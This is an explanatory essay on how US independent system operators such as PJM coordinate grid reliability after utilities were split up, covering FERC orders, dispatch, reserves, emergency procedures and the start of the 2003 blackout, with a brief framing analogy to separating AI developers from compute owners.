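# Independent system operators as coordinators of reliability among separated electricity firms, and the case for a similar body in AI

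## What did an integrated utility coordinate, and who took over when it was split up?

An independent system operator is an organisation that runs a region's high-voltage electricity grid while other companies own the power plants and, in the United States, the lines. It tells plants how much to produce, works out how much power the lines can safely carry, and gives orders when equipment fails. Seven operate in the US. Some are called regional transmission organisations (RTOs), a label from federal rules that set additional requirements.

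For most of the twentieth century, the typical American household bought its power from an integrated utility, one company that owned the plants, transmission lines and local wires in its area and ran them together. One department could keep the system stable by instructing another. In the second half of the 1990s, federal regulators and a number of states began to separate these activities so that independent power plants could compete. Once plants and lines belonged to different companies, someone else had to give those instructions. Independent system operators, most of which date from the late 1990s, took on that role. A comparable problem would arise if governments legally separated the companies that develop AI models from the companies that own the computers, and the electricity industry has about three decades of experience with who coordinates the system after such a split.

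### Why a grid needs central coordination

Paul Joskow, an MIT economist, divides electricity supply into generation, transmission, local distribution and retailing. In *Deregulation and Regulatory Reform in the U.S. Electric Power Sector* (2000), he says transmission includes scheduling power plants, matching their output to demand in real time, and managing equipment failures, as well as carrying power.

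Generation has to match demand continuously. Utilities could rarely store electricity at a reasonable cost when Joskow wrote, and although large batteries now shift some of it by a few hours, plants still generate most power almost at the moment customers use it. Customers keep drawing power as long as their circuits are closed, whether or not the supplier they pay has a plant running.

Operators monitor the balance between supply and demand through frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, which is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. All the large conventional generators on a connected grid spin in step. If customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators' momentum supplies the difference, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole grid. If it falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects plants to prevent damage, which worsens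 the shortage. Operators therefore hold reserves, which are capacity beyond current demand. Spinning reserves are plants already running below full output that can produce more within minutes. Standby reserves take longer because they have to be started.

A seller and a buyer can sign a contract for delivery along a particular line, but the current divides among all the available routes in inverse proportion to their impedance (roughly, their electrical resistance). Suppose two lines run from A to B, and the short one has half the impedance of the long one. A sale of 300 megawatts "over the short line" puts 200 megawatts on the short line and 100 on the long one. The long line may belong to a neighbouring utility that has no part in the sale and receives nothing for it. Michaels, in *The Governance of Transmission Operators*, describes these "loop flows" as a persistent defect in how the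 American industry did business, because payments followed a fictitious contract path while the power crossed several companies' territories and used capacity they had planned to use for other purposes.

The N-1 rule requires operators to run the grid so that the loss of any single line or plant does not overload the rest. Suppose each of the same two lines can carry 250 megawatts. With both in service, 375 megawatts can pass from A to B before the short line reaches its limit. But if the short line then fails, the long one has to carry all 375, so it overheats and trips. An operator who follows the rule therefore stops at 250 megawatts and leaves a third of the 375 unused. Pollitt (2011) notes in *Lessons from the History of Independent System Operators in the Energy Sector* that some networks apply a stricter version, N-2, and plan for two losses at once.

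Keeping that third empty is expensive, and anyone who wants to use it has a reason to argue that the failure will not happen today. Everybody on the network benefits from keeping it empty. Joskow calls this a "commons" problem because a major failure in one place can destabilise the entire system, and the best response may involve several generators far from the fault, whose owners did nothing to cause it. Somebody has to be able to see the whole network and call on those generators at once.

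### What one company settled internally

An integrated utility had a control room with authority over both its plants and its lines. The control room handled dispatch, which meant telling each plant what to produce over the next few minutes. It usually started with the cheapest plant and departed from that order when a line was close to its limit. The company scheduled maintenance so that a line and the plant needed to cover for it were not out of service in the same week. In an emergency, the operators could raise one plant's output, shut down another and cut off a district without first asking who would pay. When planning years ahead, the same staff could compare a new plant near a city with a new line to a cheaper plant far away, because the company would own either one.

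Economists explain this arrangement with the theory of transaction costs, the costs of negotiating, monitoring and revising deals. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1998), a research body serving the state utility commissions, applied the theory to electricity using Oliver Williamson's example of a blast furnace and a rolling mill. If the two were separate firms under a long-term contract, each would have sunk money into equipment worth little without the other. No contract can foresee every contingency, so when an unforeseen one arose, either firm could exploit the other's dependence. Under common ownership, "hierarchy becomes its own court of ultimate appeal", in Williamson's phrase, meaning that a manager decides what to do.

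Electricity fits the example closely because plants and lines last a long time, can't be moved and are useless without each other, and because contingencies arise within seconds. The National Regulatory Research Institute added that plant managers and line managers in one company had little to gain by hiding information from each other, whereas competing firms may profit from knowing something about the grid that their rivals do not. But the institute also listed the drawbacks of hierarchy (weaker incentives to save money, divisions pursuing their own aims, and meddling by managers), and it wanted competition extended to retail customers.

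### How neighbouring utilities cooperated

A utility could coordinate by internal instruction only within its own company, but the grid extended beyond it. The United States shares three large synchronised networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, with Canada and a corner of Mexico. Within them, Joskow counted more than 140 control areas, each a portion of the network in which one utility or group of utilities dispatched the plants and was responsible for reliability. None was as large as the systems that single operators ran in France, Spain or Japan. He thought this structure was "not ideally matched" to the physics of the grid.

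Utilities dealt with the mismatch partly through power pools, which were agreements to share reserves and trade cheap power. In 1927, three companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey formed what Pollitt calls the world's first pool, later named PJM. Eleven utilities set up the Southwest Power Pool in 1941 to keep an aluminium factory in Arkansas supplied. In a loose pool, the members coordinated but ran their own plants. In a tight pool, such as PJM or the pools in New York and New England, a central office dispatched the members' plants as though they belonged to one company.

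In the early 1960s utilities followed operating guides written by their own committee. On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut off 30 million people in the northeastern US and southeastern Ontario, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and in 1967 legislators proposed a federal Electric Power Reliability Act. Congress did not pass it, and in June 1968 the utilities instead founded NERC's forerunner, the National Electric Reliability Council, as a voluntary organisation. It and its regional councils wrote the protocols for keeping reserves, handling flows between control areas and discouraging free riders.

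NERC could not fine anyone who ignored the protocols. Joskow attributes their success to the fact that they applied to integrated utilities, each with its own territory, which regulators encouraged "to cooperate rather than to compete with one another". A utility could lend reserves to a neighbour that was running short without helping a rival take its customers. No one knew whether the protocols would work in an industry with a great deal of rivalry.

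### The warning of 1983

Two MIT economists, Joskow and Schmalensee (1983), worked through the difficulty in *Markets for power* well before any American state broke up a utility. They examined four ways of deregulating the industry. One resembles what much of the country later adopted, with competing generators, independent transmission companies and separate local distributors. People often cite the book as a founding text of liberalisation, and Pollitt (2024), in *Paul Lewis Joskow (1947-)*, suspects this is partly because the title lacks a question mark. But Joskow and Schmalensee opposed total deregulation and recommended caution about even partial deregulation.

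Their reason was transmission. Joskow and Schmalensee argued that anyone who ignores the critical functions of the transmission system will almost certainly reach the wrong conclusion about how to structure the industry. Much of the debate had treated the lines as a passive carrier and asked only whether power plants could compete. Hogan (2025), in *Electricity Markets*, still puts their warning near the front of his lectures. According to Pollitt, Joskow assumed that plants and lines were integrated partly because it was efficient. A forced breakup would lose that efficiency, so he preferred gradual, voluntary separation, with new long-term contracts between generators, transmission companies and retailers to do the work that common ownership had done. By 1997 Joskow had summarized what was at risk, writing that common ownership "internalizes within an organization the operating and investment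 complementarities" between generation and transmission (quoted by the National Regulatory Research Institute).

Later evidence supports this on cost. *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks* (Pollitt, 2007) cites a review of twelve studies of vertical integration in electric power, eleven of which found that it brought savings. Yet Pollitt, writing for the British energy regulator, still favoured separation. He accepted that it could create information problems between generators and grid companies if nobody invested in better information systems, but judged that on balance security of supply would probably improve, because a company that ran only a grid would concentrate on it. He based this judgement on theory and called the econometric evidence weak. He agreed with the 1983 position that the coordination had to be rebuilt, but differed over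 how hard that would be.

### Orders 888, 889 and 2000

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, issued Order 888 in April 1996 because it had found that utilities with transmission lines discriminated against other companies that wanted to use them. The order required these utilities to offer their lines to all users on published terms and to practise "functional unbundling". A utility could keep both its power plants and its lines, but it had to buy transmission for its own wholesale deals under the same tariff as outsiders, quote separate prices for generation and transmission, and rely on the same information about the grid as its customers. The companion Order 889 set up a shared electronic bulletin board for this information, called OASIS, and barred a utility's power traders from getting privileged information from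 the colleagues who ran its grid.

That last rule restricted the free exchange between plant and line operators that economists had praised in the integrated firm. This exchange helped the firm coordinate its plants and lines. It also let the firm discriminate against outside generators trying to get their power to market, and FERC could not stop that without restricting the exchange itself.

Some parties had urged FERC to go further and order utilities to sell their plants or hand their grids to independent operators. FERC chose functional unbundling as the less intrusive course and said it would reconsider if that failed. It also set out eleven principles for judging any independent system operator that utilities chose to propose. It had first suggested such operators as a way for tight power pools to comply with the new access rules, and the pools in PJM, New England and New York adopted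 the idea. The operators in California and Texas came from state mandates, while the Midwest's began without a pool or a mandate.

FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), known as Order 2000, described changes in the industry over less than four years that gave the commission reason to reconsider its approach. Utilities had sold power plants with about 50,000 megawatts of capacity since August 1997 and were offering another 30,000 megawatts for sale, together more than a tenth of the country's capacity. Sales reported by power marketers, firms that trade electricity, rose from 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995 to over 400 million in the first quarter of 1999, though much of the later total was the same power resold several times. Operators ordered emergency cuts in trades to relieve overloaded lines more than 300 times in 1998 and more than 400 times in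 the first ten months of 1999. During one week in June 1998, wholesale prices in the Midwest reached $7,500 per megawatt-hour, compared with a summer average of about $40. FERC's staff named poor communication and failed transmission lines among several causes.

The order contains evidence both for and against the 1983 warning, since coordination in planning had weakened early while real-time coordination was under strain but still working. NERC had reported that close coordination between generation planning and transmission planning was "diminishing" as utilities sold their plants and independent developers proposed most of the new ones. It had also reported that real-time reliability procedures seemed to be working for the time being, and that transmission limits had not forced any cuts in service to firm customers in the summer of 1998.

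FERC's answer was to ask every utility with interstate lines to place them under a regional body. It did not compel them. Utilities outside an approved operator had until October 2000 to file a proposal or explain what stood in their way. To qualify, a regional organisation had to have four characteristics: independence from the firms that buy and sell power, a region large enough to make sense, operational authority over the grid, and responsibility for short-term reliability. It also had to perform eight functions, which Pollitt glosses along these lines:

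1. Tariff administration and design: setting the terms and charges for use of the region's lines.
2. Congestion management: putting a price on crowded lines and making the best use of them.
3. Parallel path flow: dealing with power that spreads onto routes nobody booked.
4. Ancillary services: securing reserves, voltage support and the other services that keep the grid stable.
5. OASIS and transmission capability: running the booking system and calculating how much capacity exists and how much is still available.
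6. Market monitoring: watching for generators that use a local bottleneck to push up prices.
7. Planning and expansion: coordinating and evaluating investment in the network.
8. Interregional coordination: managing flows across the borders with neighbouring operators.

Most of what the integrated utility's control room did appears in these two lists in some form. The large omission is the planning decision about which power plants to build, which had passed to investors.

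Joskow (2003), in *The Difficult Transition to Competitive Electricity Markets in the U.S.*, describes the standard model of reform as a vertical separation paired with a horizontal merger. In this model, plants go to competing owners, while a single operator controls the network across a whole natural market. The old utilities had coordinated well within their borders but relied on voluntary cooperation across them. The reform ended common ownership of plants and network, but it gave one regional operator a view of the whole area, which had previously been divided among several control rooms.

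### Who does what now

Four roles are easy to confuse, partly because one organisation often holds several of them. A system operator runs the transmission system and its associated markets. A balancing authority, the modern name for the operator of a control area, keeps supply and demand equal inside a metered boundary. A reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and has final authority to order action to keep it stable. A standards body writes the rules but does not operate any part of the system. The table compares the area around Philadelphia, which has an independent operator, with most of Georgia, which has kept an integrated utility.

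| Role | Main task | Philadelphia | Most of Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operator | Runs the transmission system, dispatches plants | PJM | Southern Company, an integrated utility group |
| Balancing authority | Matches supply and demand within its boundary | PJM | Southern Company |
| Reliability coordinator | Oversees the wider region, gives binding orders in an emergency | PJM | Southern Company |
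| Standards body | Writes and enforces reliability rules | NERC, under FERC | NERC, under FERC |

A system operator does not always do the balancing itself. Four of the five operators that FERC had approved by 1999 each ran a single control area, but the Midwest operator did not plan to, which left balancing to the utilities in its region. NERC's role has also changed. Its rules were voluntary until a 2005 statute, passed after the August 2003 blackout, made them enforceable.

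PJM does not own the lines it runs, though operators in some other countries do. Pollitt distinguishes the independent system operator, which owns no wires, from the independent transmission system operator, which does. His main example of the second was National Grid in Britain. An operator with its own wires can plan, build and run the network as one business, and it usually gains from expanding it. The independent system operator model leaves ownership where it was, so no state has to approve the sale of its utility's lines to a company based elsewhere. Pollitt thinks this partly explains why the American bodies took that form. They are also small for the systems they run. Around 2010 PJM had 725 employees and a budget of about $252 million, for a system whose demand had peaked at 167,000 megawatts.

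FERC left the question open in Order 2000 and would have accepted either form. Michaels complained that the debate at the time was mostly assertion, since almost no studies compared the two in transmission. Britain switched forms in October 2024, when the government moved system operation from National Grid to a public body, the National Energy System Operator, which owns no lines.

FERC never got the national coverage it wanted. Joskow recounts that it proposed a compulsory standard market design in 2002, met fierce resistance from states in the Southeast and the West, and offered them more time and flexibility in April 2003. Pollitt thinks the California power crisis of 2000-2001 had already made compulsion politically impossible. The existing operators are therefore those that utilities joined or states required. PJM covers all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus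 Washington, DC. New England and New York have one operator each, as do most of California and most of Texas. The Midcontinent operator, MISO, runs from the Canadian border down to Louisiana. The Southwest Power Pool covers the plains from the Dakotas to Oklahoma and has begun to take in utilities in the Rocky Mountain states.

Together the seven independent operators serve roughly two-thirds of US electricity demand. Most of the Southeast and much of the West outside California have no independent operator, although many western utilities now trade through shared short-term markets while keeping control of their own lines. In those regions the integrated utility still dispatches its own plants over its own lines, under the same NERC standards as everyone else.

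## How does a system operator run plants and lines it does not own?

A system operator gives instructions, and the companies that own the equipment carry them out. When PJM needs more power from a plant in Ohio, it sends the owner a new output figure. When it needs a line out of service, its dispatchers call the control room of the utility that owns the line, and the utility's staff open the switches. Pollitt notes that system operators are often compared to air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft belonging to competing airlines.

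Most of these instructions come from a market in which owners offer to run their plants at a stated price. PJM can also give emergency orders that owners must obey whatever the price. A hot Wednesday in July shows how PJM uses both.

### Approving repairs

Preparations for that Wednesday start months earlier, when owners decide when to repair their plants. A turbine overhaul can take several weeks, and the region would run short of power if too many owners chose the same weeks, so owners need PJM's approval. Under the scheduling manual from PJM (2024), an owner must request a planned outage at least 30 days ahead, and PJM compares the request with expected reserves and local needs. If PJM refuses, the owner proposes other dates until PJM accepts some. No planned outage may fall in the peak season, from about mid-June to early September.

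Smaller repairs, such as fixing a leaking boiler tube, can go ahead in July but generally have to finish within nine days. If the region needs the plant, PJM can recall it with 72 hours' notice. If the plant isn't back by then, PJM reclassifies the remaining time as a forced outage, the category for breakdowns, which counts against the owner when PJM calculates how much capacity the plant can sell.

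An integrated utility bore both the cost of delaying a repair and the risk to the grid, so it could weigh one against the other. PJM may refuse or withdraw approval to take a plant out of service only to protect reserves or reliability, and it must then help the owner find a new date. But PJM also reviews requests to take lines out of service, so it can still coordinate repairs to plants and lines as the utility did.

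### Choosing which plants to start

Under PJM's market rules (2025), plant owners submit offers for Wednesday by 11:00 on Tuesday morning. In the American design, an offer usually has three parts: the cost of starting the plant, the hourly cost of keeping it running at all, and a price for each megawatt-hour it produces (Ela, Chen and Gillain). Owners also state physical limits, such as the lowest output the plant can sustain and how quickly it can raise or lower that output.

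A plant that has sold capacity, meaning a promise to be available in return for a regular payment, must submit an offer every day, even when it is out of service. Other plants can stay out of the market. Many owners can also schedule their own plants and accept whatever price results. Under the tariff of NYISO, New York's operator, suppliers submit the prices at which they will "voluntarily enter into dispatch commitments". They choose those prices but take on an obligation once the operator accepts.

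PJM then decides which plants to start and for which hours, a step called unit commitment. The calculation is hard because each plant is either on or off, so fifty plants allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, for a single hour. PJM has far more than fifty plants. To get an answer in time, operators simplify the physics. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe commitment software that uses a linear approximation of how alternating current flows, and note that operators make up for some of its defects by acting outside the market.

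By 13:30 PJM publishes a schedule and a price for every hour of Wednesday, and both are financially binding. The schedule covers only what buyers asked for, and buyers can underestimate demand. If they have bought 140,000 megawatts for late afternoon and PJM forecasts 146,000, the schedule is 6,000 megawatts short.

PJM deals with this through a second calculation, the reliability assessment. Owners can revise their offers until 14:15, and PJM then reruns the commitment with its own forecast and the latest breakdown reports. It starts extra plants where it needs them and tries to limit the cost of starting and idling them. PJM can repeat the assessment at any time, but it aims for runs at 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00. Each is an hour or two before a deadline for booking space on gas pipelines, because a gas plant scheduled too late may have no fuel.

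Even Tuesday morning can be too late to schedule a plant that takes more than a day to start. D'Antonio (2026), who directs PJM's energy market operations, told its members that PJM has scheduled plants before the day-ahead market whenever it forecasts an emergency, because of what it learned from Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. It relies on binding offers for the slowest plants, but for the others it has to use forecasts of what their owners will offer.

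### The dispatch problem

The day-ahead schedule and the instructions that PJM sends during the day both come from solving versions of the same problem. Let Pᵢ be the output of plant i in megawatts and cᵢ(Pᵢ) the hourly cost of producing it. D is total demand, and Lₗ is the most that line l can carry. Fₗ is the flow on line l with everything in service, and Fₗₖ is the flow on it after the loss of one line or plant, k. Ignoring the power that lines lose as heat, the operator has to

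minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(Pᵢ)

subject to

- Σᵢ Pᵢ = D (supply equals demand)
- minᵢ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ maxᵢ for every running plant i (plant limits)
- |Fₗ| ≤ Lₗ for every line l (line limits)
- |Fₗₖ| ≤ Lₗ for every line l and every single failure k (the N-1 rule)

The last condition adds by far the most limits. A network with 10,000 lines and 10,000 possible failures would have 100 million of them, so the software concentrates on those that are close to binding.

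The operator cannot directly set the power flow on each line. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) gives the flow from place i to place j as Fᵢⱼ = Ωᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where Ω measures how readily the line conducts and θ is the phase angle, or how far the alternating voltage at each place is through its cycle. Changing a plant's output changes the angles, and therefore the flows on every line in the area.

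Adding reserves and commitment makes the problem more realistic. Reserves require a variable, rᵢ, for the capacity that plant i holds back. Pᵢ + rᵢ can't exceed maxᵢ, and total reserves must be at least R. Commitment requires a variable, uᵢ, that equals 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off, and a term for the cost of starting it.

The solution also produces prices. If C* is the lowest total cost of meeting all the conditions and dⱼ is demand at place j, the locational price at j is ∂C*/∂dⱼ, the extra cost of supplying one more megawatt there for an hour. FERC divides this price into the costs of producing the extra energy, transmission losses, and congestion. If no line is full and losses are negligible, the price is the same everywhere. Once a line is full, an extra megawatt beyond it must come from a more expensive plant nearby, so the price there is higher than on the other side of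 the line.

### What security costs on two lines

Suppose a city in the east uses 900 megawatts. Plants in the west can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour and plants near the city at $50, and both areas have ample generating capacity. Two identical parallel lines connect west and east, each rated at 500 megawatts.

With both lines working, the west could supply the whole city, and each line would carry 450 megawatts. The N-1 rule caps imports at 500, the most one line can carry alone, so plants in the east have to produce the other 400.

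| | Without the N-1 rule | With the N-1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the west | 900 MW | 500 MW |
| Output in the east | 0 MW | 400 MW |
| Production cost per hour | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Price in the west | $20 | $20 |
| Price in the east | $20 | $50 |

The rule guards against the loss of a line and adds $12,000 an hour, because 400 megawatts cost an extra $30 each. Whether it is good value depends on how often lines fail and what a blackout costs. Suppose a failure without the rule would black out the city for two hours, and customers lose $10,000 for every megawatt-hour they don't receive. One blackout would then cost $18 million, as much as following the rule for 1,500 hours, so the rule would pay for itself if a line failed at least once in that time, which is about two months. Operators apply the rule whatever the odds, rather than making this calculation each day, partly because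 a failure can spread well beyond one city and cost far more than the local outage. They can sometimes allow somewhat higher imports, because many lines can exceed their normal rating for a short time while local plants increase their output.

An integrated utility that owned all these plants and both lines would choose the same 500 and 400 megawatts. It would face the same physical limits, since technical constraints on committing plants affect integrated utilities too (FERC 2015). Its control room would order the western plants to hold output at 500 megawatts and the eastern ones to start, and the utility would charge customers enough to cover the $30,000 and the cost of building the plants and lines.

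An operator achieves this schedule with prices and instructions. Prices of $20 per megawatt-hour in the west and $50 in the east just cover the costs of the plants in each place, so no owner gains by departing from the schedule. The city pays the eastern price for all 900 megawatts, or $45,000 an hour. The plants receive $30,000 of this, and the remaining $15,000 is a congestion charge on the 500 megawatts of imports. PJM passes such money on, mainly to holders of financial transmission rights, which are contracts that compensate buyers for price differences between two places. The operator's own costs are small by comparison. Anaya and Pollitt, in *Regulating the Electricity System Operator*, put them at around 50 cents per megawatt-hour for a typical American operator, which would be $450 an hour here.

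The equivalence depends on owners offering their plants at cost. The utility's control room knew what its own plants cost to run, while an operator sees only offers. If one company owned all the plants in the east, it could offer them at $500, because the operator has to get 400 megawatts from plants on that side of the lines. PJM therefore tests whether any three suppliers are together indispensable for relieving a crowded line. If an owner fails the test, PJM caps its offer, usually at a cost-based figure that the owner must keep on file. PJM also checks cost-based offers above $1,000 before they can affect prices, and does not let any part of an offer above $2,000 set the market price.

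Start-up costs cause a different problem. Suppose the operator needs 100 megawatts from a plant for an hour. Starting the plant costs $5,000 and running it costs another $5,000, but the price is $50 per megawatt-hour, so the market pays the owner only $5,000. A utility that owned the plant would start it and absorb the loss. An operator has to cover the remaining $5,000 with a separate "make-whole" payment, or the owner would be better off refusing.

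### Every five minutes

By Wednesday afternoon demand has moved away from the forecast and a few plants have broken down. Before PJM can correct the schedule it has to know what the grid is doing. Thousands of meters report flows and voltages, but some are slightly wrong and others have stopped working. A program called a state estimator combines the readings with the equations of power flow to compute the most plausible condition of the whole network. The usual method looks for the state x, a voltage and phase angle for every point on the grid, that minimises

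Σₘ ((zₘ − hₘ(x)) / σₘ)²

where zₘ is the reading of meter m, hₘ(x) is what that meter would show if the state were x, and σₘ is the meter's typical error. Suppose three lines meet at a substation with no plants or customers. The meters show 100 megawatts flowing in on one line, and 60 and 50 flowing out on the others. These readings can't all be right, because what goes in must come out. If the meters are equally reliable, the best estimate is 103.3 in, and 56.7 and 46.7 out. With enough overlapping readings the program can also identify a badly wrong meter or fill in for a missing one. PJM normally gets a new solution every minute. A state estimator that was not working properly was one reason why operators in the Midwest missed the danger before the blackout of August 2003.

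Contingency analysis starts from this estimate. The software removes one line or plant from its model, calculates where the power would go, and compares the new flows with the ratings. It repeats this for each failure on its list. If imports in the example rose to 560 megawatts, each line would carry 280 and every meter would look normal. But the analysis would show that losing either line would put 560 on the other. Dispatchers would treat that as a violation and raise output in the east immediately, even though nothing had failed. NERC's standards require operators to assess their systems this way at least once every 30 minutes.

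The dispatch program then solves the problem again for a moment about ten minutes ahead, allowing for how quickly each plant can change its output. Suppose a plant is producing 300 megawatts and can move by 4 megawatts a minute, but its last instruction was 340. It can't get past 320 in the next five minutes, so the program starts from 320 and picks a target between 300 and 340 for the five minutes after that. When a dispatcher approves the solution, PJM sends the new targets to the plants and calculates prices to match. This happens every five minutes. Another program looks two hours ahead and recommends which quick-starting plants to switch on.

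People still make some of the decisions. The dispatcher can adjust the demand forecast up or down, so each run produces several solutions for different levels of demand, and the dispatcher chooses which to send. A solution may also go unused if the data look wrong or the software fails.

Reserves cover the minutes before a new dispatch can take effect. PJM's emergency manual (2026) requires enough reserves that can respond within ten minutes to cover the largest single loss on the system, and at least half of them must come from plants already spinning. PJM also holds a slower reserve that can respond within 30 minutes. It sets the size of this reserve in advance by adding a rate for demand above the forecast to a rate for breakdowns, then multiplying the sum by the forecast peak. With a peak of 150,000 megawatts and rates of 2 and 3 percent, the requirement would be 7,500 megawatts.

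Gas supply needs its own version of the N-1 rule because a single pipeline can feed several power stations, and its failure could remove more generation than the loss of any one plant. PJM has no authority over pipelines, so it can only prepare for their failure. When it considers such a failure credible, it raises the 30-minute reserve to at least the combined output of the plants on that pipeline.

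### From alerts to load shedding

If reserves still look too small, PJM takes a series of emergency measures. The stages below come from its manual, which PJM revised in June 2026 to add the capacity advisory as the first stage.

| Stage | Timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity advisory | Usually three to five days ahead | PJM announces that capacity is getting tight, and owners update their plants' availability and fuel limits |
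| Alerts | A day or more ahead | Owners put off maintenance, stop risky tests and get slow plants ready to start within 48 hours |
| Load management | 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice | Customers enrolled in demand response programmes make compulsory cuts |
| Maximum generation | Real time | Plants run above their normal maximum, and PJM recalls exports and buys emergency power |
| Voltage reduction | Real time | Utilities lower the voltage on local wires, normally by 5 percent |
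| Load shedding | Within five minutes of the order | Utilities disconnect customers |

PJM issues warnings between these stages so that utilities have staff in place before an order arrives. Dispatchers can change the sequence or skip steps. For a sudden loss, they can use a single command, "Deploy All Resources", to order every running plant to go to full output and every idle one to start. They also tell neighbouring operators how severe the emergency is, using a common scale of three energy emergency levels. At the third level, an operator can't maintain its minimum reserves.

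Some steps help much more than others. In PJM's latest test, cutting the voltage by 5 percent lowered demand across the region by only 0.7 percent. When demand is 150,000 megawatts, that is a reduction of about 1,050 megawatts, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Recalling exports can pass the shortage to a neighbour. PJM tries to be flexible if a recall would force the neighbour to disconnect customers, but not when it needs the power to avoid disconnecting customers in its own region.

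Load shedding comes last, and PJM's dispatchers have what the manual calls "absolute authority" to order it. They calculate how much each area has to cut and call the utilities, which must disconnect at least that much within five minutes. Each utility chooses which circuits to disconnect under a plan drawn up beforehand. The plan has to protect hospitals, emergency services and the electric compressors that keep gas flowing to power plants, and where possible it rotates the cuts among neighbourhoods. If orders come too late and frequency keeps falling, automatic relays disconnect more blocks of customers. PJM's instructions are to use every remaining measure before frequency falls to 57.5 hertz, when power stations start to disconnect automatically.

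PJM follows a similar sequence when there is too much power. On a mild, windy night, demand can fall close to the lowest output that the running plants can sustain. PJM issues an alert when the gap is 2,500 megawatts or less. It can then drop the price to zero, order plants to cut output in equal proportion down to their emergency minimums, and recommend which ones to shut down.

### Why owners comply

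PJM gets much of its leverage from controlling access to its market. Only members can buy or sell there, and members sign an operating agreement that obliges them to follow "all directives" PJM gives to manage an emergency. PJM can direct a plant owner to start up, shut down, cancel maintenance or send staff to an unattended site, and can direct a line owner to rearrange the network or cut off customers.

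Public law also binds the companies that sign the agreement. PJM's tariff, which sets its terms and charges, takes effect only through FERC, so a member that breaks it answers to a federal regulator as well as to PJM. NERC's reliability standards separately require companies to follow operating instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal, and federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. Texas is an exception on market matters. Its operator answers to the state's utility commission and legislature, as FERC's *RTO in America* explains.

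On ordinary days, money influences plant owners more than legal threats do. Suppose a plant sells 100 megawatts for 5 p.m. in the day-ahead market at $40, then breaks down, and the real-time price rises to $300. The owner receives $4,000 for the sale but has to buy the 100 megawatts back for $30,000, so it loses $26,000 in an hour. Such losses are largest when the grid is shortest of power. PJM also measures what plants that sold capacity deliver during certain emergency steps, charges those that fall short, and pays a bonus to those that deliver more than their share.

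All of this depends on information that the old utility already had in its own files. Owners must report every reduction in what their plants can produce, along with fuel shortages, ramp rates, and a forecast of availability for the next seven days. They must also report any single fault that could stop several units at once. PJM can check much of this against its meters, but it relies on the owner to report the condition of a boiler or the amount of oil in a tank.

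Finally, PJM can override its market's results. It can start a plant that the auction did not choose, and in an emergency it can call on plants' emergency capacity whether or not it has accepted any bids for extra power. FERC's *Operator‐Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets* examines why operators intervene and links this to the difficulty of building every physical constraint into the market's software. For instance, a dispatcher may know that an area needs a particular plant to maintain its voltage, a need that the software's simplified equations don't represent.

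When the operator uses this discretion to run an extra plant, the plant often earns less than it costs to run. The operator makes up the difference and recovers the money from other market participants through a charge known as uplift. Participants can't easily predict this charge, and the published price no longer shows what it cost to keep the system secure. FERC's *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018), or Order 844, required operators to publish these payments and the commitments behind them, but left operators free to intervene.

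### What the operator cannot order

Outside an emergency, an owner can refuse to run a scheduled plant, which a plant manager at an integrated utility could not do. When an owner refuses, PJM checks whether the grid needs the plant. If it doesn't, the owner only pays the resulting charges. If it does, the owner "may still elect to not run" under the market rules, but PJM records a forced outage in addition to the charges.

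In an emergency the duty to obey is much stricter, but some limits remain. PJM may not cut off customers in one zone solely because another zone is short of capacity. This keeps the customers of a utility that has arranged enough supply from losing power because a neighbouring utility hasn't, though PJM can still cut off customers wherever it must to relieve a dangerously overloaded line. Many generators on customers' own sites that take no part in the market, such as backup units, don't have to run unless their owners agree. If a plant has reached its pollution limit, its owner has to ask the environmental regulator for a temporary exemption. PJM can help with the request but can't grant it.

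PJM has the least control over what happens inside the power station. It decides when an owner may carry out a repair, but it can't make the owner repair anything, replace an ageing turbine, insulate pipes against frost, hire more staff or sign a firmer contract for gas. NERC's standards now cover some of this, including preparation for cold weather. For the rest, PJM relies on penalties after a plant fails to perform, and a plant with no fuel or a cracked boiler can't start when PJM orders it to. The managers of an integrated utility could send a repair crew and pay for it from the same budget that would bear the loss if the plant failed.

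PJM also can't order a company to build a power plant. The 2005 statute that made reliability standards enforceable says expressly that it doesn't authorise FERC or NERC to order new generation or transmission either. When an owner wants to retire a plant, it gives notice, and PJM studies whether the grid can do without the plant. If it can't, PJM can offer to pay the owner to keep the plant open while the lines are reinforced, but the owner can refuse.

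## What went wrong in August 2003, and what powers did coordinators gain afterwards?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The trouble began around Cleveland on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility that ran its own control area. Its reliability coordinator was MISO, the new system operator for the Midwest, which had much less authority over its members than PJM had. The American and Canadian governments investigated together, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

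### The afternoon in Ohio

The day was hot, but demand in FirstEnergy's Ohio area reached only 12,165 megawatts, well below its record of 13,299. Cleveland and Akron imported much of their power and relied on nearby plants to hold up the voltage, because the "reactive power" that does this travels poorly over long distances. At 13:31 one of those plants, the 597-megawatt Eastlake 5, tripped when its operator tried to get more voltage support out of it. The grid was still secure. Investigators later modelled its condition at 15:05 and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

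By then FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program in the control room stalled while processing an event. Nothing alerted anyone to the failure, since FirstEnergy had no alarm for the alarm system. At 14:41 the server running the program crashed and passed the stalled program to its backup, which crashed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the first server at 15:08. They thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't tell the operators about it or ask whether the alarms worked. The operators could still have called up live readings screen by screen, but they had no reason to, because silence normally meant nothing had changed.

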